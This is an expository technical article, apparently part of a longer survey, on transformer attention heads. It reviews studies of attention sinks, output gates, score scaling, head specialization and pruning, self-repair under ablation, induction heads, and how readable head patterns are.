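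OpenAI's two open-weight models of August 2025 use a sink term, even though they have 64 query heads in each layer. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each head has its own learned term, which allows it to attend to no token.

A fixed sink term becomes less effective as the input grows. With 10,000 positions that all score −3, $Z$ is about 498, and the gate in the example rises to 0.98 even though nothing in the text is relevant. A gate also cannot reverse dispersion, because it shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

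### Gates on the output

A separate output gate does not depend on $Z$. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) computed the gate from the residual stream at the current position, using a sigmoid. They compared gates with extra heads in language models that have 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token, and trained every model on 400 billion tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

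| Model | Added parameters | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 query heads | none | 6.026 | 58.8 |
| 48 query heads | 201 million | 5.953 | 58.5 |
| 32 query heads, one gate per head | 1.6 million | 5.792 | 60.1 |
| 32 query heads, one gate per output entry | 201 million | 5.761 | 60.8 |

Adding one gate per head lowered perplexity about three times as much as adding 16 heads, with less than a hundredth as many added parameters. The average attention weight on the first token also fell from 46.7% to 7.3% with one gate per head, and to 4.8% with one gate per entry.

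To find out why, Qiu and colleagues restricted the gate to values between 0.5 and 1, so it could no longer switch anything off. The first token's share rose back to 45.1%, which is strong evidence that ordinary heads use sinks to switch off. Perplexity was 5.900, still better than without a gate, and normalizing each head's output without a gate gave 5.847. Much of the improvement is therefore unrelated to sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute this part to the nonlinear step between the value and output matrices, which otherwise act as a single linear map.

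Removing sinks made little difference on texts no longer than those used in training. On RULER, a set of tests with long inputs, gated models scored 79.8 and ordinary models 79.5 at 32,000 tokens, the longest input in their training. After the team, from Alibaba's Qwen group, stretched the models' position encoding to cover 128,000 tokens, the gated models scored 58.8 at that length and the ordinary models 31.7. The team suspects that a sink pattern adapts poorly to the altered encoding.

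Gates can also change what the remaining sinks do. When Fesser and colleagues added gates to an image model, the average number of sinks with near-zero values fell from 0.25 per image to zero, but the number that send a shared vector to all positions rose from 0.09 to 3.80. Accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image classification test, was slightly higher with gates (61.0% against 60.2%).

### Weights that need not sum to one

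Sigmoid attention applies a sigmoid to each score separately, so all the weights can be close to zero at once. In models with 1 billion parameters, Gu and colleagues found that it cut the share of heads with a sink from 45% to 2.5% but raised the loss slightly, from 3.07 to 3.10. In smaller models, dividing the sigmoid weights by their sum brought the sinks back, so sinks depend more on this normalization than on the exponential function.

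Without a sum, though, the total weight grows with the input. A score of zero gives a sigmoid weight of 0.5, so 1,000 irrelevant positions with that score would have a total weight of 500. *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention* (2024) recommends adding a negative number to every score to correct for length. Adding about −ln *n* gives a position with a score of zero a weight of about 1/*n*, as in softmax. But a relevant position with score *s* then has the weight

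$$\sigma(s - \ln n) = \frac{e^{s}}{e^{s}+n}$$

which also shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. The correction therefore brings dispersion back, and without it the irrelevant positions can swamp the relevant one.

### Scaling the scores with length

Multiplying the scores by the logarithm of the input length prevents dispersion more directly. Suppose one score exceeds *n* others by a gap $\Delta$, and the head multiplies all scores by $c \ln n$. The exponential of the scaled gap is $n^{c\Delta}$, so the top position's weight is

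$$\frac{n^{c\Delta}}{n^{c\Delta}+n} = \frac{1}{1+n^{\,1-c\Delta}}$$

This weight approaches one as the input grows if $c\Delta$ is greater than one, but still approaches zero if $c\Delta$ is less than one. The proof of dispersion does not cover this case, because the scaling depends on *n*.

*Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* compares this scaling with a sink term in a model of 0.6 billion parameters that has to name the document that answers a question. The table gives the percentage of questions for which the model's first answer was right, on a benchmark called HotpotQA:

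| | 500 documents | 2,500 documents | 10,000 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 97.0 | 64.2 | 0.5 |
| Sink term | 95.0 | 58.0 | 1.0 |
| Score scaling | 96.5 | 85.8 | 56.8 |

Scaling makes a large difference where a sink term makes almost none, as the formulas predict. However, it does not solve the problem completely, because it can widen the correct document's lead but cannot correct scores that favor the wrong document. On another benchmark, the study measured how much weight the correct document received in the relevant heads of one layer. Between 500 and 10,000 documents, the odds in its favor against all the others fell by a factor of about 2,800. The increase in the number of documents explains a factor of only 20. The remaining factor of 140 arose because the correct document's scores fell relative to the others.

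### Subtracting one pattern from another

The Differential Transformer, which Ye, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2024, computes two softmax patterns in each head and subtracts one from the other before averaging the values:

$$r = \sum_j \left(a^{(1)}_j - \lambda\, a^{(2)}_j\right) v_j$$

The model learns $\lambda$. Weight that both patterns give to irrelevant positions partly cancels, while a position that only the first pattern picks out keeps its weight. The combined weights sum to $1-\lambda$ and can be negative. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the patterns are equal, the head adds nothing.

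This is the change that extra heads come closest to reproducing. Two ordinary heads can compute the same difference if they share their values and the second head's output matrix is $-\lambda$ times the first's. Two heads can also solve Ran-Milo's task this way, without a sink at the ordinary positions. The Differential Transformer builds the subtraction into each head, so training does not have to find two matching heads. Ye, Dong and colleagues reported better language modeling than with ordinary transformers of the same size. But both patterns still disperse as the input grows, so the difference between them shrinks.

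## Do the heads of a trained model attend to different things?

Many heads in a trained model attend to different things, although the usual training loss does not require it. The loss depends on the model's predictions, which the heads affect only through the sum of their outputs in each layer, so swapping two heads in a layer does not change the loss. If two heads started with identical weights, every training step would change both in the same way, and they would stay identical. In practice heads start with random weights, so they differ slightly. Training can enlarge these differences or leave several heads doing much the same thing.

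### How heads come to differ

Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Specialization of softmax attention heads*, followed this process in a layer simple enough to describe with exact equations. Each sequence contains one relevant token, and the rest are noise. The relevant token is noise plus a signal that combines a few fixed directions, with weights that change from one sequence to the next. The layer has to return the relevant token. Each head compares one trainable vector with every token to get its scores, and the layer averages the heads' outputs.

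Suppose the signal has two parts, one that is always the same and one whose sign flips at random between sequences. At first all the heads move together towards the constant part, because attending to it helps on every sequence. The flipping part gives them no common direction, so they separate along it only after their small initial differences have grown, some moving towards the positive version and others towards the negative one. In a simulation with vectors of 10,000 numbers, this separation took about ten times as long to begin as the first stage. For vectors of *D* numbers, the initial differences are about $1/\sqrt{D}$ in size and grow exponentially, so the delay is proportional to log *D*.

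If several parts of the signal vary, the heads separate along the strongest one first and then along weaker ones in turn. Sagitova and colleagues compare this to how language models learn statistics of word pairs before longer patterns.

Heads can differ without each representing a single feature. When two parts vary, softmax heads in this model tend to learn the four combinations of signs rather than one part each. When the team trained the layer to detect handwritten digits, each softmax head's vector mixed several digits.

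When heads divide the work this way, a head that does not suit the current sequence still dilutes the output, because its softmax weights must sum to one. Suppose one head detects the positive version of a signal and another detects the negative version, in a sequence of five tokens. If the signal is positive, the exponentials of the first head's scores might be 96 for the relevant token and 1 for each of the others, which gives the relevant token a weight of 0.96. The second head gives that token almost no weight and spreads its attention over the four noise tokens. Averaging the two heads leaves the relevant token with a weight of only about 0.48. Permanently turning down the second head would not help, because that head detects the signal when it is negative.

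For signals like this one, Sagitova and colleagues prove that the error of ordinary softmax heads stays above a fixed level however strong the signal is. A sink term removes this floor, because it lets the unsuited head switch off. They also propose a softmax that divides by a total over all heads:

$$\tilde a_{hj} = \frac{e^{s_{hj}}}{\sum_{h'}\sum_{l} e^{s_{h'l}}}$$

If the second head's exponentials are about 0 for the relevant token and 1 for each of the rest, the total is 104 and the relevant token's weight is 96/104, or 0.92. With this shared normalization, each head in the digit experiment learned a clearly different digit. However, the layer lacks the value and output matrices that could filter out part of the noise in a real transformer.

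Extra heads are less harmful in another solvable case. *Training Dynamics of Multi-Head Softmax Attention for In-Context Learning* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2024) studies prompts that list inputs and outputs of a linear rule, which the model must apply to a new input. The rule changes with every prompt, but it always splits into the same independent tasks, each with its own part of the input and of the output. During a slow warm-up, each head develops a slight preference for one task. The loss then drops suddenly as each head settles on its task, and finally the weights converge.

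When there are as many tasks as heads, the best possible single head has *H* times the error of multi-head attention, where *H* is the number of heads. A single head has only one set of attention weights over the examples, so it has to compare them with the new input on all parts at once, including those that only add noise for a given task. However, the proof assumes that the model's initial weights already match how the input divides into tasks, so it explains how heads share out the tasks but not how the model would learn this division.

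### The studies of 2019

Nobody has a list of the tasks that make up ordinary language, so researchers looked for specialized heads in trained models. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) examined the 144 heads of BERT-base. They treated each head as a classifier that needs no further training and predicts, for each word, the other word with the largest attention weight. They checked these predictions against the grammatical links in an annotated newspaper corpus, and compared their accuracy with that of the best rule of the form "always choose the word two places to the left".

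| Link | Best head | Best fixed-distance rule |
|---|---|---|
| Determiner (such as "the") to its noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
| Direct object to its verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Preposition to its object | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Subject to its verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| Modifying noun to the noun it modifies | 70.4% | 70.2% |

Some heads clearly track a grammatical relation, but the last row shows that a respectable accuracy can come from distance alone. No single head did well across all relations. The best one reached 34.5% overall, against 26.3% for always choosing the next word. A small classifier that combined the attention patterns of all the heads with word vectors reached 77%, so the information was spread over many heads.

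Clark and colleagues also found simpler specialized heads, including four that gave over half their weight to the previous token and five that gave over half to the next token. Yet heads in the same layer often had similar patterns, which Clark and colleagues suggest may come from attention dropout, a training method that randomly sets some attention weights to zero.

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) also asked which heads a model needs. They trained models to translate from English and studied the 48 heads that read the source sentence. Some heads pointed to a neighboring word at least 90% of the time, and others followed grammatical relations, such as the one between a verb and its object. In every model, one head in the first layer pointed to rare words. In the model trained on film subtitles, this head pointed to the rarest word in 66% of sentences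 that contained an uncommon word.

Voita and colleagues removed heads by multiplying each head's output by a learned gate and continuing training with a penalty on the number of open gates. On the news translation task, a model with 10 of the 48 heads stayed within 0.15 BLEU of the full model. On subtitles, which have shorter sentences, four heads were enough to stay within 0.25 BLEU. Heads with a recognizable role were generally removed last, and a model with 17 heads left still had all the roles the team had identified.

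They then pruned all 144 heads of the English-Russian model, including those that write the translation. For comparison, they trained models from scratch with the same heads in each layer:

| Heads left | BLEU after pruning | BLEU when trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | – | 29.6 |
| 75 | 29.62 | 29.47 |
| 58 | 29.36 | 28.95 |
| 36 | 29.06 | 28.56 |
| 26 | 28.90 | 28.41 |

The pruned models did better at every size, by up to half a BLEU point. Extra heads can therefore help a model learn useful roles for its heads during training, even if the finished model doesn't need them all. But training continued during the pruning, and some surviving heads that had attended to neighboring words began to follow grammatical relations as well, so a small loss in BLEU does not mean the removed heads had done nothing useful.

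*Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* avoids this difficulty by removing heads without any retraining. In an English-French translation model, the researchers switched off each of the 96 heads that read the source sentence, one at a time. Only eight removals changed the BLEU score significantly, and four of those raised it. Most layers also worked about as well with only their best head. The main exception was the last layer linking the translation to the source, where keeping only one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

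Fewer heads could be removed when they were taken from the whole model at once. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads, and a BERT model about 40%, without a noticeable drop in performance. Beyond that, performance fell sharply. If nearly any head can be removed alone but most cannot be removed together, their functions must partly overlap.

The same researchers repeated the pruning while training a smaller translation model. In the first two epochs (passes through the training data), the score fell in proportion to the number of heads removed, so all heads mattered about equally. From the tenth epoch, the model could lose up to 40% of its heads and keep 85 to 90% of its score. This fits the solvable models, in which heads are similar at first and specialize later.

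Adler thinks the storage limit described earlier helps explain both why heads specialize and why pruning can be safe, since a layer with more total key dimension than it needs to store its relations can lose some of it without harm.

### Redundancy in large language models

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, looked for inactive heads in 14 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They tested 12 criteria for identifying these heads, such as a large weight on the first token or a small output. For each input, they set the outputs of the selected heads to zero. With the best criterion for each model, they could do this to an average of about 12% of heads while keeping MMLU accuracy within 1% of its original level. The share ranged from 5.8% in a Qwen model to 20.6% in an OLMo model.

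The selection of heads changed with each input, so an engineer could not permanently delete them. Attention weights were a poor way to find these heads. Choosing heads by their weight on the first token found fewer than 5% on average, while the most reliable criterion was the length of a head's output relative to its layer's average. Fine-tuning hardly changed the distribution of these scores, so the heads' behavior seems to form mostly during the initial training.

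*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* calls the unequal use of heads "head collapse" and treats it as a failure of training. The study measures a head's activity by the attention weight it places outside its sink, or by its output gate if it has one. In models of 0.6 to 2 billion parameters, the inequality in activity between heads grew during training and then leveled off, whether the models used plain softmax, sink terms or gates. The paper cites earlier work, including that of Sandoval-Segura and colleagues, for the claim that over 25% of heads can be silenced, but Sandoval-Segura and colleagues report an average of about half that.

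As a remedy, the researchers added a penalty on the variation in activity within each layer. If $g_h$ is the average activity of head *h*, the penalty is proportional to

$$\left(\frac{\text{standard deviation of the } g_h}{\text{mean of the } g_h}\right)^2$$

Two heads with activities of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.4, so this quantity is 0.64. It falls to zero if both have an activity of 0.5. The penalty raised the average score on ten benchmarks in every comparison, by the following number of points:

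| Model size | Plain softmax | Sink term | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 1.28 | 0.80 | 0.92 |
| 1 billion | 0.76 | 0.48 | 1.29 |
| 2 billion | 1.37 | 0.15 | 1.40 |

Each of these gains is based on one reported score per model, but nine improvements out of nine are unlikely to be chance. They suggest that some of the less active heads had unused capacity. But a head with low activity can still be useful, like the apostrophe head in Gemma 7B, which is inactive on most tokens but has a clear function. Equal activity also doesn't guarantee that heads do different things, since two identical heads would satisfy the penalty. The better evidence for variety is that the set of active heads changed more between datasets with the penalty than without it.

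Some heads may specialize by language. Naufil (2026, *Do Multilingual LLMs have specialized language heads?*) switched off 384 heads of the multilingual model Aya-23, one at a time, and tested it on the same 500 questions in English and Hindi. Removing some heads changed the score in only one language, while removing others changed both scores or neither. With so many heads and so few questions, some heads would look language-specific by chance, and GPT-3.5, the older language model that graded the answers, may have made mistakes. Naufil notes that heads whose removal had no effect might serve other languages or act as backups that matter only when another head is missing.

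### Why harmless removal proves little

Ablating a component means removing or replacing its output. This measures how well the rest of the network does without the component, which can differ greatly from what the component does in the intact network. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers ablated one attention layer of a language model, another attention layer increased its effect and made up for part of the loss.

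*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure this. Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct token, but removing the head lowers that token's final logit by only 0.2. Later components have made up the other 0.3, so judging the head by the final logit alone would underestimate its direct contribution by more than half. Later components also sometimes work worse after an ablation, which makes the removed head look more important than it was.

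The first known case came from GPT-2 Small completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A few heads called name movers attend to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. If researchers remove them, later heads make up for much of the loss, and *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces this to two mechanisms. Some later heads also copy names, but the name movers' output makes them attend less to "Mary", so they attend to it more and copy it when the name movers are gone. Other heads lower the logit of a name that the model is already about to predict. Without the name movers, they suppress "Mary" less, which helps its logit recover. Two of these suppressing heads account for 39% of the repair.

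The suppressing heads do not react to damage, since they work against the name movers all the time. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair in general works like this. They tested it in four language models that had to judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried more than half of the decision. Instead of deleting these core neurons, the team moved their activity in steps from its value on a true statement to its value on a matching false one, or the reverse. They then measured how much various later components contributed to the right answer. If $\lambda$ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the neurons carry no information and −1 when they carry the opposite answer, the contribution was close to a straight line:

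$$E(\lambda) = b + \gamma\lambda$$

A negative $\gamma$ means that the component counteracts the core neurons. Suppose the core contributes $5\lambda$ to the right answer and a later component contributes $1 - 2\lambda$. Their total is 5 − 1 = 4 in the intact model ($\lambda = 1$) and 0 + 1 = 1 with the core's information removed ($\lambda = 0$). The loss is 3 instead of 5, although nothing has switched on to replace the core. The contribution of a true emergency backup would stay flat until the core's signal was nearly gone and then rise.

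Of the 81 later components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. Most of this evidence comes from one task and from neurons that Ahmad and colleagues selected because they promote or suppress words about truth. But in the GPT-2 task with the names, seven of the ten heads they could test also followed a straight line, and all seven worked against the name movers.

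A small loss in performance after pruning therefore shows only that the remaining network can do the task. The evidence that a head is idle is stronger if its output is also tiny in the intact model, as it was for most of the heads that Sandoval-Segura and colleagues silenced. If removing a head with a large output has no measurable effect, the head may have a duplicate, or a later component may be canceling its output.

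### Forcing heads to differ

If training leaves heads redundant, an obvious remedy is to penalize them for being alike. Lin and colleagues did this in *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017), a few months before the transformer appeared. Their model summarized a sentence with 30 softmax patterns, which they called hops. If each row of a matrix *A* holds one pattern, the penalty is

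$$P = \lVert A A^{\mathsf T} - I \rVert_F^2$$

where *I* has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the double bars mean the sum of all squared entries. Each entry of $AA^{\mathsf T}$ is the dot product of two patterns. Entries off the diagonal measure how much two different patterns overlap, and a diagonal entry equals one only if a pattern puts all its weight on a single position. For two heads, the penalty works out as follows:

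| Head 1 | Head 2 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| All on position 1 | All on position 2 | 0 |
| Half each on positions 1 and 2 | Half each on positions 3 and 4 | 0.5 |
| Half each on positions 1 and 2 | Half each on positions 1 and 2 | 1 |
| All on position 1 | All on position 1 | 2 |

The second row shows that the formula penalizes spread-out attention as well as overlap between heads. It therefore pushes each head to concentrate its attention, which people often criticize a single softmax for doing.

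The penalty made the patterns more varied. Without it, many of the 30 hops overlapped. In one example, where the model had to guess an author's age, these hops put much of their weight on the uninformative word "it", while the model trained with the penalty focused on "mail-replies spam". The effect on accuracy was less clear, and Lin and colleagues called it "not so obvious" on SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

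*Enhancing Sentence Embedding with Generalized Pooling* (2018) proposes penalties at three different places: on the heads' parameters, on their attention weights and on their outputs. The version for parameters charges a pair of heads only while their matrices are closer than a chosen distance:

$$P = \mu \sum_{i<j} \max\!\left(\lambda - \lVert W^i - W^j \rVert_F^2,\; 0\right)$$

Heads with different parameters can still behave the same. Rotating a head's queries and keys together changes both matrices but leaves every attention score the same. Penalizing similarity between heads' attention weights or outputs is a more direct way to encourage different behavior. Clark and colleagues found the similarity of BERT's heads surprising because a 2018 study had found that encouraging heads to behave differently can improve translation.

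More varied attention patterns are not always better. Two heads can usefully attend to the same word if their value matrices extract different information from it. The two-head solution to Ran-Milo's task requires matching patterns at most positions, because the heads' outputs have to cancel. Two heads attending to the same attention sink would receive the highest penalty in the table, although neither adds anything to the residual stream.

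## Do more heads give patterns that people can read?

Heads can attend to different things without being easy to read, because a distinct pattern may still make no sense to a person. There is strong evidence that some heads are readable, but weaker evidence on whether most are, or on whether adding heads makes a model more readable.

### How an induction head works

The best-understood head with a readable attention pattern is the induction head, which helps a model repeat sequences from earlier in a text. If a text contains A B and later A again, an induction head at the second A attends to B and makes B more likely as the next token. For example, if "Mrs Dursley" appears early in a story, the head raises the probability of "Dursley" after the next "Mrs".

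In an ordinary transformer, one head cannot do this alone. At the second "Mrs", the head has to give "Dursley" a high score, and that score depends on the key at "Dursley". Before any attention has taken place, the residual stream there contains only "Dursley" itself, with no sign that "Mrs" came before it. Two heads in different layers solve the problem together (treating each word as one token):

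1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At "Dursley", it adds information about "Mrs" to the residual stream.
2. In a later layer, the induction head computes its keys from this added information. The query at the second "Mrs" matches the key at "Dursley", so "Dursley" gets most of the weight.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies "Dursley" to the position of the second "Mrs", which raises the logit of "Dursley".

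This works for any A and B, even if the pair never occurred in training. Researchers can therefore find induction heads by giving a model *N* random tokens followed by the same *N* tokens again. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) scores each head by the average weight that tokens in the second copy give to the correct position in the first:

$$\text{induction score} = \frac{a_{N+1,\,2} + a_{N+2,\,3} + \dots + a_{2N-1,\,N}}{N-1}$$

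If *N* is 5, position 6 repeats position 1, so the formula counts the attention weight from position 6 to position 2. A perfect induction head scores 1. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that the highest scores in eight small language models ranged from 0.87 to 0.98, while a random head would score about 0.01.

### Does the pattern do the work?

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tracked these heads through the training of many models. They measured in-context learning, the use of earlier text to improve later predictions, as the loss at the 50th token of a text minus the loss at the 500th. In models with at least two layers, this difference rose from under 0.15 to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, the same period in which induction heads formed. A difference of 0.4 means that the model typically gives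 the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th token as at the 50th.

The models also began to make the mistakes that induction heads would cause. In the opening of a Harry Potter book, the models got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

To test whether the heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at one position with the key before it:

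$$\tilde k_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))\,k_{j-1}$$

Here $\alpha$ is a learned number. The key at "Dursley" can now include "Mrs" without a previous-token head, so one layer is enough for induction. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had shown little of before, and deeper models developed it earlier than usual. Removing the induction heads from small models without feed-forward layers eliminated almost all of their in-context learning. The team did not remove heads from its largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational.

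Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested a larger model, Llama-3-8B, which has 1,024 heads. The model saw ten labeled examples and had to say whether a new sequence followed the same rule, such as repeating two letters (X H X H). Crosbie and Shutova replaced the outputs of the 1% of heads with the highest induction scores by their averages. In a separate test, they left those heads in place and only stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed similar ones. The table gives accuracy in percent, where guessing would score 50:

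| Rule | Full model | Induction heads removed | Only the pattern blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two letters repeat | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| One letter, then another three times | 91.5 | 67.9 | 68.7 | 86.5 |
| Letters mirror around the middle | 80.4 | 53.0 | 56.5 | 74.6 |
| A fruit, then an animal | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |

On the letter tasks, blocking the pattern hurt performance nearly as much as removing the heads, so most of what these heads contributed depended on the pattern that a person can see. The effect on the word task was small, but removing 3% of heads increased it, lowering accuracy to 69.4%.

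Previous-token heads matter in large models too. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) gave Gemma-2 9B sums whose answers were all one too high, such as 1 + 1 = 3, and the model then answered new sums one too high as well. Removing the previous-token heads almost completely restored ordinary addition.

Induction heads only partly explain in-context learning, however. In *Reading Without a Reader*, removing the single best induction head clearly reduced copying in some small models but had a weak effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the feed-forward block in the same layer had about as large an effect or larger. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) concludes that models learn a task from a few examples mainly through function vector heads, whose outputs represent the task itself. Because the two groups of heads overlap, the study removed each group while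 sparing the top heads of the other. Crosbie and Shutova did not separate the groups this way, but they did test blocking only the induction pattern, which partly addresses the overlap.

### Abilities that appear with a pattern

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the moment when a model learns such patterns. They used saved checkpoints to trace the training of Pythia models in five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten runs per size that differed in their random starting weights. In one task, the model had to complete a repeated string, for example by predicting "9" after the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8.

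The probability of the right answer stayed very low for much of training and then jumped between two neighboring checkpoints. The timing varied from run to run, but larger models learned the task earlier on average. All ten runs succeeded at 160 and 410 million parameters, while some runs of smaller models never learned the task. At the jump, one head changed from nearly uniform attention to a previous-token pattern, and another to a copying pattern like that of an induction head. Similar jumps occurred when models learned to continue a numbered list, to repeat a word ending, and to identify who received something in a sentence about Mary and John.

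They then tested whether the patterns were what the earlier checkpoint lacked. They recorded a head's attention weights just after the jump and put them into the checkpoint from just before it, leaving everything else unchanged, including the values. Doing this for up to 16 heads at once recovered most of the improvement. Apart from the patterns, the earlier checkpoint therefore already had most of what it needed for the task.

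The effect was spread over many heads, and copying more of the patterns raised the probability further. The relevant heads also varied with the prompt. In the 410-million-parameter models, two prompts for the copying task shared an average of 6 of their top 16 heads (about 1.5 would be expected by chance), so a person who had read the relevant heads for one prompt would have missed many of those used for another.

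The study's sample of heads is also biased toward readable ones. To focus on interpretable behavior, Baherwani and colleagues excluded heads that were turning into attention sinks, and they showed only a few of the others. They used simple tasks and leave open whether the result extends to larger models and more sophisticated abilities.

### Why more heads might help training find patterns

Baherwani and colleagues found that adding heads lowered the final loss on artificial tasks where the correct attention pattern is known. In one task, the input was 16 random bits, and each of the 16 output bits was the parity of three input bits. A one-layer model had to learn which three bits to attend to for each output. With the total width fixed at 128, even a model with 128 heads of width one learned this task quickly. On another task, where the model also had to infer a rule from the context, models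 with heads that narrow learned much more slowly than those with fewer, wider heads.

They suggest that each head has an independent chance of learning a useful pattern during training, so having more heads makes it more likely that at least one will. For example, if each head had a 5% chance of learning the pattern in a given period, the chance that at least one would learn it would be 34% with eight heads and 56% with 16.

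Part of the evidence fits this explanation. When Baherwani and colleagues pushed the scores towards the correct pattern, an eight-head model learned the parity task almost immediately, so it had enough capacity and had lacked only the pattern. The explanation would also fit Voita and colleagues' finding that pruned models did better than models trained from scratch with the same number of heads. But Baherwani and colleagues did not test whether the searches are independent, and in the case they examined closely, two heads learned the pattern for one output together. The explanation also concerns how easily a model learns, and more heads could make learning easier without making the model easier to read.

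### Are most heads readable?

Estimates of the share of readable heads vary widely because studies count different things. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) tested heads for six simple patterns, such as attending to the previous token, the current token or the first token. A head fits a pattern if it gives the target at least 30 times as much weight as uniform attention would. The paper reports that 17 to 19% of heads do identifiable specialized work in three models with 124 to 410 million parameters.

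That figure mostly reflects how many heads Xu classified. In the two smaller models, Xu classified only 30 of the 144 heads, so the share could not have exceeded 21%. In the largest, Xu classified 80 of 384. Between 81% and 93% of the classified heads fit one of the patterns. But Xu had selected those heads because their outputs varied strongly with the input, so the unclassified heads may be different.

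Counting attention sinks as readable patterns could reverse the answer. Xu notes that at least 70% of heads in the 410-million-parameter model and in models with about 1 billion parameters fit the first-token pattern. By that measure most heads are readable, but the label often shows only where a head puts its attention weight when it contributes nothing to the output.

*Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters* (2024) gives a higher estimate without using attention patterns. It calculates from a head's weights which output tokens the head promotes for each input token, then uses GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to describe any regularity. For example, one head promotes "Water" when the input is "water". In GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B, GPT-4o described a regularity for 60 to 96% of heads in the middle and upper layers, and for 20 to 60% in the early and last layers.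 Human judges agreed with GPT-4o about whether there was a regularity in 80% of cases. These results suggest that people can often describe part of what a head writes, but they don't show that people can read where it attends.

Readable heads are not always the most important. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) contrasts two earlier results. In a 2019 study, the head whose removal did the most damage in each layer was usually not readable. In the pruning experiments of Voita and colleagues, however, most surviving heads had recognizable roles. Pruning may explain the difference, because the surviving heads kept changing during the process and may have become more readable.

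### Does adding heads make a model more readable?

All the evidence so far comes from looking for readable heads in models with a fixed number of heads. To learn whether more heads help, researchers have to train otherwise similar models with different numbers of heads and compare their patterns, which very few have done.

Quirke and Barez (2023) made the most direct comparison in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*. They trained one-layer transformers to add two five-digit numbers, and the models learned the task with two, three or four heads.

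With three heads, each one attends to a different pair of digits at each step. In 54321 + 77779 = 132100, the model finds the thousands digit of the answer as follows:

| Head | Digits it attends to | What the model needs from them |
|---|---|---|
| Third | 4 and 7 (thousands) | They add up to 11, so the digit is 1 before any carry |
| Second | 3 and 7 (hundreds) | They add up to 10, so there is a carry of 1 |
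| First | 2 and 7 (tens) | They add up to 9, so there is no carry from this pair alone |

Adding the carry to 1 gives the correct digit, 2. Quirke and Barez believe the feed-forward layer combines the three results, though they did not test this. When they tested the heads on questions without carries, removing the third head raised the loss from 0.05 to 3.7, while removing either of the others raised it only to 0.08.

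They also used the patterns to predict an error. Because the model computes each answer digit from only three pairs of digits, it should fail when a carry must pass through a longer chain, and it did have high loss on such sums.

When the model had two heads, a single head attended to several pairs of digits, which suggests it was handling several tasks. With four heads, two had patterns that overlapped perfectly, yet removing either one raised the loss, so Quirke and Barez think the two were sharing one task. The model was easiest to read with three heads, which matches the three pairs of digits it used for each answer digit.

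In this example, going from two to three heads made the model more readable, but going from three to four did not, so more heads do not always help. The example does not give a rule for choosing the number of heads in a language model, because nobody knows how many separate tasks ordinary text involves. Quirke and Barez also published only one pattern for each head count and judged the patterns by eye. They chose three heads for their main analysis because that number gave the clearest separation, so the readability of that model is partly a result of selection.

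Kerce and Fox (2026) measured a wider range in *The Dual-Stream Transformer*. They trained small language models of width 512, with 4 to 16 heads per layer, on grade-school teaching materials. To measure how distinct the heads were, they averaged each head's pattern over many texts and compared every pair of averages. A pair scores 0 if the two average patterns are the same and 1 if they do not overlap.

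| Heads | Distinctness | Average entropy | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.42 | 3.2 | 2.86 |
| 6 | 0.51 | 2.9 | 2.84 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 2.6 | 2.82 |
| 12 | 0.78 | 2.3 | 2.81 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 2.1 | 2.80 |

As the number of heads grew, their patterns consistently became more distinct and more concentrated. If the entropies use natural logarithms, the effective number of positions attended to fell from about 25 to about 8. But neither measure shows that a person could read the patterns. Two heads that attend to different arbitrary positions are perfectly distinct, and concentrated patterns tend to overlap less whatever they mean. Distinctness does capture one aspect of readability, though. The addition model with four heads would score worse on it than the one with three, because two of its four heads match.

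The result may also depend on the models' unusual architecture. Information passes between heads in an attention layer only through one learned number per pair of heads, and a separate stream stores the output of the feed-forward layers. These restrictions may encourage heads to specialize in ways they would not in an ordinary transformer.

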